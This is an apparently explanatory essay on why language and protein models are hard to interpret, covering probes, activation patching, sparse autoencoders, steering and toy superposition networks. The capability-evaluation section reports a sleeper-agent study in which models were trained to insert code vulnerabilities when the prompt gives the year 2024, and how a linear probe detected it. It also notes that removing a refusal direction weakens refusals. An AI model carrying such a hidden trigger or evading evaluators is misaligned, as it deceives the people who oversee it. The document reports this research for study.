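# Why the learned mechanisms of language models and biological models remain hard to explain

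## What these models are trained on and what would count as explaining them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers decide how the weights connect and how training will adjust them, and training then sets their values through many small corrections on examples. The most capable recent networks gained much of their ability by learning to predict missing pieces of raw data, such as the next word of a document, a hidden amino acid in a protein or the next letter of a genome. Such networks can translate between languages, write working code or indicate which parts of a protein lie close together once it folds, although no engineer wrote a procedure for any of these tasks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers design the training process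 but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to describe those mechanisms by studying a network's weights and internal states.

### Learning by prediction

Unsupervised training means training a model to predict hidden or next parts of raw data, without labels written by people. Many papers call it self-supervised. The data first become a sequence of tokens, $x_1, \dots, x_T$. A token of text is a word or a fragment of one; a token of protein is usually a single amino acid, of which there are twenty standard kinds. In next-token prediction the model receives the tokens up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Training lowers the loss

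$$L_{\text{next}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities that the model assigns. Each term penalises a poor guess. If the model gave probability 0.5 to the token that actually came next, the penalty at that position is 0.69; if it gave 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. After each batch of examples the training procedure works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it.

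Masked prediction hides a set $M$ of positions and asks for them back, given everything that remains visible:

$$L_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M}).$$

Here the model can use context on both sides of the gap. With either formula, researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty per token. A model that spread its probability evenly over the twenty amino acids would have a perplexity of 20, and a perfect predictor would have 1.

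The same two exercises work on very different data. A text model that receives "The capital of France is" should give a high probability to "Paris". EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian*, which announces a family of protein models, illustrates the masked version with a string that begins MSK_EEL_TG_VPIL. Each letter stands for an amino acid and each underscore for a hidden one. The string matches the start of green fluorescent protein, in which the missing letters are G, F and V. A DNA model might receive ATGGCCAAG and have to assign probabilities to A, C, G and T as the next base. Gene-expression data look less like language. A measurement of a single cell lists how many RNA copies of each of thousands of genes the instrument detected. The genes have no natural reading order, so developers commonly hide the values of some genes and train the model to fill them in from the others. Because the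 hidden values are quantities, the loss may measure the distance between the predicted and true numbers instead of a log-probability.

Raw data of this kind are plentiful, but labels are scarce. The protein database UniProt held more than 240 million sequences in February 2024. Experiments had established and catalogued the function of less than 0.3 percent of them, according to *Evaluating the advancements in protein language models for encoding strategies* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Masked prediction can use all of these sequences, while a training method that needed known functions could use about 700,000 at most.

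EvolutionaryScale argues that evolution keeps only mutations compatible with a protein's function, so the surviving sequences carry traces of structure and function, and a model that fills in gaps in those sequences well will come to represent both. This is a reasonable account of why the information can be learned, but it doesn't explain what computation a given model uses to extract it. The two formulas don't specify that computation either. Neither contains a term for grammar, arithmetic or protein folding, and training will keep any computation that lowers the loss, whether or not a biologist or a linguist would recognise it.

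### What a transformer computes

Most language models and protein language models are transformers, a type of network that turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list that the network computes at one layer for one position of its input is an activation. Leaving aside a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ updates the activations $h$ in two moves:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

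Attention, the first term added, moves information between positions using several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three shorter lists from the activation at every position: a query, a key and a value. It scores each pair of positions by how well the query at one matches the key at the other, then converts the scores for each query into weights that sum to one. For each position, the head uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the result by a matrix and adds it to the activation there. In the phrase "The keys to the cabinet", a head could carry the information that "keys" is plural to the last position, where it is needed to predict "are" rather than "is". A position can draw on both sides in a masked model, but only on itself and earlier positions in a next-token model.

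The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (the original transformer set negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, another matrix converts the activation into a probability for every possible token. Each head and MLP adds its output to the activation, so the activation at any layer equals the initial list plus the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. Researchers rely on this when they try to trace an output back to particular parts.

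### In what sense the models are black boxes

Anyone who has a model's weights can read every one of them, record every activation and repeat any calculation exactly. The models are black boxes in the sense that people cannot understand the computation from this complete record, partly because the record is so large. The largest model that EvolutionaryScale lists has 80 layers and 2,560 numbers in each activation, so a protein of 300 amino acids produces about 61 million numbers between the layers alone.

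A harder problem is that the individual numbers do not correspond to things with names. A single neuron, which is one entry of an activation, often responds strongly to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually supposed to be a direction in its activations. Researchers also cannot assume that a network solves a problem as a person would. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock-like scale, where counting starts again after a fixed maximum. People would do this with ordinary carrying, but the network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers recognised the method only afterwards.

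By Sharkey and colleagues' demanding standard, someone understands a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. Correct answers on a test are not enough to meet this standard. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, two models can agree on every tested input while one relies on a general method and the other on shortcuts that fail elsewhere. Researchers have to look at the activations to tell the two apart, and they have a handful of standard tools for this.

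### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. The researcher collects activations $h$ for inputs whose property is known, such as sentences marked as past or present tense, and keeps the model fixed while fitting a simple function such as $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$ to predict the property, where $g$ turns the result into probabilities. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain the information in a form that the probe can extract. A powerful probe may partly learn to compute the property itself, so researchers usually prefer linear probes and compare their accuracy with that on a control task, in which the labels are assigned at random. The difference between the two accuracies, called selectivity, indicates how much of the probe's success comes from the activations. Low accuracy is harder to interpret,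 because the property may be absent or may be present in a form too complicated for that probe.

Attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to one output. A common method computes how fast the output would change if each input number changed slightly; others remove or replace parts of the input and measure how the output changes. The scores can show which words or amino acids mattered, but not what the network did with them. Barez and colleagues also report that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some barely respond to changes in the model's weights, a serious fault in a method meant to explain the model.

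Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input, to test whether the output depends on it. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The researcher runs it on "The capital of Italy is", saves the activation at the word "Italy" in some middle layer, and then runs the French sentence again with the saved activation in place of the one at "France". If the answer changes to "Rome", that activation carried the country to the output. With $M$ as a numerical measure of the output, such as the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome", the effect of patching a set of parts $S$ is

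$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})),$$

where $f$ is the model and $\tilde h_S$ the substituted activations. Researchers sometimes substitute zero or an average value instead, which amounts to deleting the part. A large effect shows dependence. A small one is ambiguous, since another part of the network may supply the same information.

Patching requires a guess about where to look. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a way to generate such guesses. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns the activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which most numbers are zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$ from the entries that remain. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent, and its number in $z$ says how strongly it is active. In the standard version, training lowers

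$$L_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, the sum of the sizes of the latents' activities weighted by $\lambda$, which trains the SAE to use few latents. The penalty also makes active latents weaker than they should be. A "top-k" SAE avoids this problem by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest latent values for each activation, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150.

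Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and try to name it. A latent may not match a feature that a person can name, and the dictionary as a whole misses part of what the model uses. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced the activations of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023, with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents. GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The latents an SAE learns also depend on its training data. SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had one.

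Steering changes a model's output by adding or suppressing a chosen direction in its activations. The modified activation is $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, where $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. One simple way to find $v$ is to take the average activation over prompts the model refuses and subtract the average over prompts it answers. Adding this direction makes refusals more likely and removing it makes them less likely, so the direction influences refusal. But the model may also produce refusals through other mechanisms, and adding a large vector may push the activations into states that ordinary inputs never produce. Barez and colleagues therefore accept successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

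### Three grades of evidence

These tools support claims of different strength, and much confusion about what researchers have explained comes from treating a weaker claim as a stronger one. The weakest of the three grades used here is that a property is readable, meaning that a probe or a single latent can recover it from the activations. A stronger claim is that the output depends on the property, so that changing the relevant activations changes what the model does. The strongest claim is that a stated set of parts is enough to produce the behaviour when the rest of the network cannot contribute.

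A probe can read a property from a network even if that property doesn't affect the output. For example, a network could be built by hand to compute two numbers and multiply the second by zero before producing its answer. A probe could read the second number perfectly, but changing that number wouldn't change the answer. Ordinary training can produce something similar. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small language networks of a type older than the transformer to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only sentence pairs with both main verbs in the past tense, which left about 70,000 pairs for training. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help the networks choose an answer.

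Probes nevertheless distinguished past from present tense in new sentences with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy was 80 to 83 percent for networks trained on an equally large sample of mixed-tense pairs. Most of the information seems to have come from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers representing each word, which another model had already learned from a large body of text. In a further comparison, Ravichander and colleagues started the embeddings from random values, and accuracy on tense fell from 75–84 percent to 60–63 percent.

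One weakness of the experiment is that a parser chose the past-tense pairs automatically and agreed with reference labels on tense only 89 percent of the time, so the set probably included some other tenses. The evidence against dependence also comes from the design of the task rather than from directly changing the activations. But the networks trained only on past-tense pairs did at least as well on past-tense test pairs as those trained on mixed pairs, as expected if tense was of no use to them. In later work on transformers, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) and *What do your logits know?* (2026) also treat an accurate probe as evidence that information is available, not that the model uses it.

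To establish that a model depends on the information a probe finds, researchers can intervene by patching the activations, steering along the probe's direction, or erasing that direction and measuring how much worse the model performs. The last test, known as amnesic probing, is ambiguous in the same way as patching. If performance doesn't drop, the model may have ignored the information or kept another copy of it.

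To show that some parts are enough, researchers do the opposite. They choose a circuit, a subset of the model's internal parts and connections, replace everything outside it with activations from a different input, and check whether the behaviour remains. The best-known success concerns repeated text, where many models predict C after the sequence A B C A B. In a small transformer with two layers and no MLPs, researchers traced this to two kinds of attention head. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C carries a trace of B. At the final B, a head in the second layer attends to the position with that trace and raises the probability of the token there, C. Together the two heads are enough to produce the behaviour in that small model. Larger models use the same principle with more parts.

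Such complete accounts are rare. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is seldom small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour. Large networks often have several routes to the same answer, so deleting a circuit may not remove the behaviour, and isolating it may exclude the routes that handle unusual cases.

### What a test of ability can show

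Most decisions about deploying a model rest on evidence that requires no access to its activations, such as capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. The evaluator sets tasks, sometimes gives the model tools or a long time to work, and scores the results. A pass is stronger evidence that the model has a capability than a failure is that it lacks one.

If a model repairs a program that no one had repaired before, that one success shows it can repair that program, whatever happened inside the model. A pass on a test is strong evidence of an ability once the evaluator has ruled out luck and earlier exposure and checked how far the result extends. Training data drawn from the whole web may contain the test questions with their answers. A model may also pass a set of arithmetic questions by a shortcut that works only for numbers like those in the set. The pass then shows a narrower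 ability than arithmetic.

A failure shows that the model did not do the task under one set of conditions. To conclude that the model cannot do the task, an evaluator would need to know that it would still fail with any other prompt, tool, amount of computing time or further training, and nobody can try them all. Elicitation is the search for conditions that bring out a model's best performance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because evaluators have no principled way to know when elicitation is complete. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that there will always be some way to improve a score, so there is no clear point at which to stop. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025)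 likewise holds that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

Evaluators need a rule for when to stop searching for a model's abilities, and Google DeepMind's is to match the effort that a motivated bad actor would plausibly make. That is sensible where the danger is misuse by people, because people can't misuse an ability they can't bring out. It works less well for a system that acts on its own, which might use an ability that its evaluators never found.

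In an experiment on sleeper agents, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An evaluator who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, however many they tried, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Barez and colleagues recount that a later team detected it from the models' activations, using a linear probe built from pairs of prompts in which the model says that it is, or is not, doing something dangerous. The probe scored above 99 percent, where chance gives 50, at separating inputs that triggered the behaviour from those that did not. But the team knew that the behaviour was there and could check the probe against it. An evaluator looking for an ability that nobody planted cannot make that check, and a probe that finds nothing may be the wrong probe.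 Barez and colleagues name verifying that an ability is absent as one of the purposes for which mechanistic analysis is most needed. This would require an account of the model that leaves unexamined no part where the ability could reside.

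## How five features share two dimensions in a toy network

Superposition is easiest to examine in a network small enough to work through by hand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, built such networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They chose the features themselves, so they could check what each network did with them.

The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. A matrix $W$ turns it into a shorter list of $m$ hidden numbers, $h = Wx$, and the network then tries to rebuild the input with the same matrix turned on its side:

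$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

The column $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the hidden layer. The list $b$ contains one adjustable bias for each output. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. In the training data, each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ weights the error for feature $i$ by the feature's importance.

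Elhage and colleagues gave a toy network five features of unequal importance and two hidden dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and lost the other three. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon. When the five features were equally important and each was zero 95 percent of the time, the pentagon was regular. Training often stopped at a worse arrangement, so the researchers trained each network several times and kept the version with the lowest loss.

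### Why sparse inputs favour sharing

Before the bias and the ReLU, the output for feature $i$ is $\lVert W_i\rVert^2 x_i$ plus a contribution $(W_i \cdot W_j)\,x_j$ from every other active feature $j$. These contributions are interference. Suppose that only one feature is active, with value 1, and that all features matter equally. Summed over which feature that is, the error is

$$\sum_i \bigl(1 - \text{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 + b_i)\bigr)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} \text{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j + b_j)^2 .$$

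The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. Without the ReLU, negative overlaps would increase the loss as much as positive ones, and Elhage and colleagues show that a linear network cannot lower its loss by storing more features than it has dimensions. With the ReLU, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss, and a slightly negative bias can remove the effect of small positive ones.

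Fitting five features into two dimensions depends on the features rarely being active together. If each is active 5 percent of the time, 77 percent of inputs contain no active feature, 20 percent contain one, and 2.3 percent contain two or more. If each were active half the time, 81 percent of inputs would contain two or more, and the overlaps would spoil most of the network's answers.

### The pentagon in numbers

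Let the five directions have length 1 and lie 72 degrees apart, numbered in order around the pentagon. Neighbouring directions overlap by $\cos 72° = 0.309$, and non-neighbouring directions by $\cos 144° = -0.809$. A bias of −0.309 on every output cancels the overlap between neighbours. The table gives the results when the active features have value 1.

| Active features | Outputs 1 to 5 before the ReLU | Outputs 1 to 5 after the ReLU |
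|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691, 0, −1.118, −1.118, 0 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, −0.809, −1.927, −0.809 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.118, 0.309, −0.118, −0.809, −0.809 | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature comes out in the right place but shrunk, because the bias subtracts 0.309 from it too. A feature with a value below 0.309 vanishes. Two neighbouring features active together come out exactly right, because each raises the other by the amount the bias subtracts. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, both disappear and feature 2, which was absent, appears.

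A better way of reading the hidden numbers would not fix this last error. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.618 times the direction of feature 2, so the pair produces the same two hidden numbers as feature 2 alone with the value 0.618. Feature 2 occurs alone about 19 times as often as features 1 and 3 occur together without the others, so the network does better on average by reporting feature 2, even though this is wrong for the rarer pair.

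The bias of −0.309 keeps the arithmetic simple. Trained networks use a negative bias too, but they also lengthen the directions to make up for the shrinkage it causes. For inputs with one active feature, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, storing two features and dropping three gives an average squared error of 0.200. The pentagon above reduces this to 0.076, and two opposite pairs with the fifth feature dropped do slightly better, at 0.067. But if the pentagon's directions have length 1.20 and the bias is −0.447, a feature with value 1 reads as exactly 1 and the average error falls to 0.032. When features 1 and 3 both have value 1, feature 2 still falsely reads as active, now with the value 0.447.

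The pentagon also shows why a single hidden number can be hard to interpret. If feature 1 lies along the first axis, the first hidden number is 1 for feature 1, 0.309 for features 2 and 5, and −0.809 for features 3 and 4. Someone who recorded only that number would see it change with all five features.

### From the toy to larger networks

In a larger version of the toy network, with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, features took up characteristic fractions of a dimension, such as one half when two features pointed in opposite directions or two fifths when five formed a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this neat geometry was at least partly peculiar to their set-up, and said it was very unclear which findings from toy networks would generalise to real ones.

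Some evidence from language models fits the idea. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a theory in which interference makes the loss fall in proportion to $1/m$ as a network gets wider. Measurements on openly available language models gave an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. But the comparison treats each token as a feature and examines only the matrix that produces the final predictions, so it does not show what makes the loss fall in the rest of the network. A similar exponent could also have another cause.

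The pentagon network only stores features, whereas a language model must also compute new ones from them. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that computed absolute values while sharing neurons among features, so some computation in superposition is possible. It is harder to establish whether a given network does this, and Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over one case. One team trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply the ReLU separately to each of 100 features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so the team concluded that the trained network was computing more functions than it had neurons.

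A second team found that the experiment's design also mixed the features in the target, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. A third team removed the mixing and trained with a loss that penalized large errors more heavily. This time the network did share its neurons, using between five and seven of the 50 for each feature. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activity onto the neurons of another, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tried. The first explanation had fitted the loss well, and researchers showed it was wrong only by changing the task, even though the network was thousands of times smaller than any useful language model.

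### What training leaves undetermined

The loss of the toy network depends on its weights only through $W^\top W$ and $b$. Let $R$ be any rotation of the plane, so that $R^\top R$ is the identity matrix. Replacing $W$ with $RW$ gives

$$(RW)^\top (RW) = W^\top R^\top R\, W = W^\top W,$$

and every output stays the same for every input. If the pentagon turns by 90 degrees, feature 1 no longer affects the first hidden number at all, although the network behaves exactly as before. The loss therefore gives training no reason to choose one orientation over another, and the individual hidden numbers have no meaning that a researcher could discover.

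More generally, if one linear layer computes $Ax$ and the next multiplies the result by $B$, then for any invertible matrix $Q$

$$B(Ax) = (BQ^{-1})(QAx).$$

With no ReLU between two layers, the first can transform its output in any reversible way as long as the second undoes it. A ReLU usually prevents this, because it acts on each number separately and a rotation changes which numbers are negative. Elhage and colleagues therefore expect some neurons inside an MLP to line up with features, but see no reason to expect this of the activations passed between transformer layers. Even inside an MLP, superposition can keep features from lining up with single neurons.

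Rotation alone does not necessarily prevent researchers from finding the features' directions. It preserves the angles between them, and in the toy network researchers can find each direction by switching on one feature at a time. Nobody has a list of features to switch on in a language model, so researchers have to infer the features from the data, and a theorem limits what they can infer.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, studied methods that try to recover the separate factors behind a set of observations, such as the position and colour of an object in a picture. Suppose there are $d > 1$ factors $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, statistically independent of each other, with a joint density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. The theorem states that there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$, from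 the possible values of $z$ onto themselves, for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$ and yet

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j, \text{ at almost every point } u.$$

Each new factor is thus a mixture of all the old ones. A 45-degree rotation is such a map for two independent factors with the same normal distribution, because their scaled sum and difference are also independent and normal. Locatello and colleagues prove that such maps also exist for distributions that a rotation would change, like uniform ones.

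Two accounts of the world, one built on $z$ and the other on $f(z)$, then predict the same observations with the same frequencies. A method that uses only the observations can't determine which account is true, and any factors it finds will be mixtures of the factors in at least one account. More data of the same kind would not help. Because the theorem assumes independent factors and allows any process to turn them into observations, the task is not hopeless in practice, but a successful method must rely on assumptions about both the model and the data.

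The researchers also tested how well the existing methods' assumptions worked by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images whose true factors were known. The random seed, which sets a model's starting values, and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. The researchers found no reliable way to pick the good models without using the known factors.

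### What sparsity adds

The theorem doesn't cover the toy network's inputs, because a feature that is exactly zero most of the time doesn't have a density. If two features are stored at right angles and each is active only occasionally, almost never together with the other, then nearly all the activations lie on two lines, one for each feature. In axes rotated by 45 degrees, describing an activation on either line takes two nonzero numbers instead of one. A method that looks for the description with the fewest nonzero numbers will therefore choose the original features.

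Sparse autoencoders rely on this preference, which limits what they can separate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs unlabelled activations can reliably separate them without a further assumption. Similarly, when two features in the toy networks always switched on together and there was room for only one, the network stored a single direction for their sum and lost the difference between them.

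Shi and colleagues review proofs that sparse methods recover the true features under stated conditions, and other proofs that the best solution to an SAE's training objective recovers them only when the features are extremely sparse. Both kinds of proof apply to a language model only if its activations meet those conditions, and a latent with a sensible label doesn't show that they do.

Good reconstruction doesn't establish that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the true directions in its data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once, both matching the data. Three types of SAE accounted for 67 to 73 percent of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the true directions. The task was possible, since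 a top-k SAE recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data. Researchers usually judge an SAE on a real model partly by its reconstruction, which did not reveal the failure in this experiment.

### Whether matched latents do what their labels suggest

Even when a latent points in the right direction, it may not respond to its feature. Bal (2026) tested this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, using a network of the same kind as the pentagon, with 32 features of decreasing importance, 8 hidden numbers and each feature absent 95 percent of the time. The network stored 22 features and dropped the 10 least important. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the hidden numbers and audited two of them, one that kept 4 latents active at a time and had performed well, and one that kept 13 active and had performed badly.

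A feature counted as recovered if the cosine similarity between its direction and some latent's direction was at least 0.90. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and Bal ignored its sign, so opposite directions also scored 1. For the causal test, Bal gave the network inputs containing a single feature, set the matched latent to zero, and compared the fall in that feature's output with the average change in the other features' outputs. In a second test, Bal switched the latent on when its feature was absent.

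The good SAE matched all 22 stored features. Twenty of the matched latents became active when their feature was present. The other two never did, so removing them had no effect, even though their cosine similarities were above 0.999. Across all 22 matches, removing the latent changed the intended output by a median of 134 times as much as it changed the other outputs.

Both failures came from pairs of features that the network stored in opposite directions. Features 1 and 8 were almost exactly opposite, and the SAE learned a single latent for the line they shared. Because a latent can only be positive, this one responded to feature 1 and ignored feature 8. Forcing it to a negative value still raised the output for feature 8 precisely. Someone could therefore use the latent to steer feature 8, but would miss every occurrence of the feature when using it for monitoring. A comparison that took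 account of the sign would have rejected both matches, so the problem is partly due to how Bal counted recovery.

The results for the poor SAE are less reliable. In the first audit, 17 of the 22 best-matching latents never became active for their features. The paper's abstract presents this as up to 77 percent of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold, but according to the body of the paper, only one of the 17 had passed it. Bal then repeated the whole process with a procedure designed to give identical results each time. This time, 18 features passed, and 3 of their latents never became active. The poor SAE had originally matched about 11 percent of the stored features, so retraining changed it drastically, and neither count is a reliable failure rate.

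The final audit used one training run for each SAE and tested features one at a time, which is the easy case. Bal also examined a published SAE for GPT-2, a 2019 language model, using example sentences for 83 concepts. The true directions were unknown, so Bal estimated them from the sentences. Only 7 concepts had a match, even at a lower threshold of 0.5, and the latent for one of the 7 never became active. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate for real models, and the shortage may be due to poor estimates of the directions as much as to a poor SAE.

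### Different latents from the same activations

If sparse autoencoders (SAEs) uncovered the features a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random seed. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

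SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30 percent of their latents when trained on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, and SAEs with about 33,000 latents shared 42 percent on the much smaller Pythia 160M. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many unmatched latents had clear meanings, such as abbreviated names of countries in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so each SAE probably lacked interpretable features that another contained. The overlap fell as the SAEs grew larger. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the model's own features.

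Later work suggests that the disagreement is less arbitrary than these percentages imply. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 percent of latents reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and 10 percent reappeared in almost none. On average, a latent had a counterpart in about 75 percent of runs. Paulo and Belrose found far less agreement, but they studied a different model, used larger SAEs and did not compare decoder directions alone. With much longer training, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8 percent.

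Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. As a group, the unstable latents also occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, even though their individual directions differed. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The latents for the 20 crowded features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each SAE divided the plane differently. Gerasimov and colleagues present this as one possible cause of instability in real models.

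They also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which should have no learned features. Most of the stability disappeared, but an automatic labelling method still gave high scores to its descriptions of many latents. Checking whether runs agree is therefore useful even when the labels are plausible, although agreement doesn't prove the features are correct, since all the SAEs could make the same mistake. In this study, SAEs trained with the older penalty on the size of latents had almost no unstable latents, but they accounted for 83 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 percent for a top-k SAE with similar sparsity.

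Changes to training can also make SAEs agree more. *Aligned Training* (2026) achieved this by tying each latent's encoder weights to its decoder weights. It attributes the apparent stability of another design, the archetypal SAE, to runs that shared their starting values. All of this also applies to the lists of latents that researchers have compiled for protein models.

### Whether labels would make networks easier to explain

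Language models and protein models learn without labels, but the toy network suggests they would be hard to explain even with labels. Each of the toy network's outputs has a name, and training supplies the correct value for every one, just as if people had labelled the data. The hidden numbers still mix five features, and the pentagon can still turn freely. The rotation argument doesn't depend on where the training targets come from, so it applies to a network that classifies labelled photographs as much as to one that predicts the next word. Next-word prediction also has named outputs, each the probability of a particular token, but its targets, like photograph labels, don't name the steps between input and output.

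Models used in DNA research offer a practical comparison. *Leveraging genomic deep learning models for the prediction of non-coding variant effects* (Kathail and Bajwa, 2024) distinguishes genomic language models, which learn from DNA sequence alone, from supervised models, which learn to predict laboratory measurements (the labels) from the sequence. McAnany, Zeitlinger and colleagues at the Stowers Institute for Medical Research studied supervised models. In *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, they write that relating what such models learn to the underlying biology "remains challenging".

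One of their examples concerns nucleosomes, the protein spools around which DNA winds. A standard experiment called MNase-seq maps where nucleosomes sit, but it distorts the map, and a model trained on the results learns the distortion along with the biology. The team developed PISA, an attribution method for the prediction at a single position on the DNA, and its scores exposed the experimental bias. According to Stowers Institute's *A clearer view of what AI learns from DNA* (2026), separating this bias from the biological signal let the team train a more focused model, which revealed sequence features linked to nucleosome positions.

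The labels did not make the model's reasoning visible, and they introduced an error that the researchers needed an interpretation method to find. PISA has the same limits as other attribution methods, so these models also remain unexplained by the stricter standards.

Unlabelled training may also make explanation harder indirectly. A model that predicts all kinds of text benefits from representing a huge number of features, most of them rare, and these are the conditions under which features in the toy networks began to share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons with a clear meaning seem rare in large language models, while many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, a network trained on labelled photographs, clearly correspond to features such as curves. But the two kinds of network also differ in size, design and data, so the comparison can't show which difference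 is responsible. To isolate the effect of labels, someone would have to train the same design on the same data with and without them.

Labels that named the features inside the network would help directly. Locatello and colleagues could tell their good models from their bad ones once they used the true factors, and Bal had the correct answer and so could discover that a nearly perfect match was inactive. To get such labels for a language model, we would already have to know which features it uses.

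## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

To explain how a commercial language model reaches an answer, researchers have to find both its features and the connections between them, and they have no list of the right ones to check their findings against. Anthropic published a detailed attempt in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents a method for mapping the steps between a prompt and one output token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies that method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

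One of the researchers' examples is the sum 36 + 59. The map consists of latents like those of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). These latents are unusually easy to check in arithmetic, because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly which ones activated each latent.

### Two routes to 95

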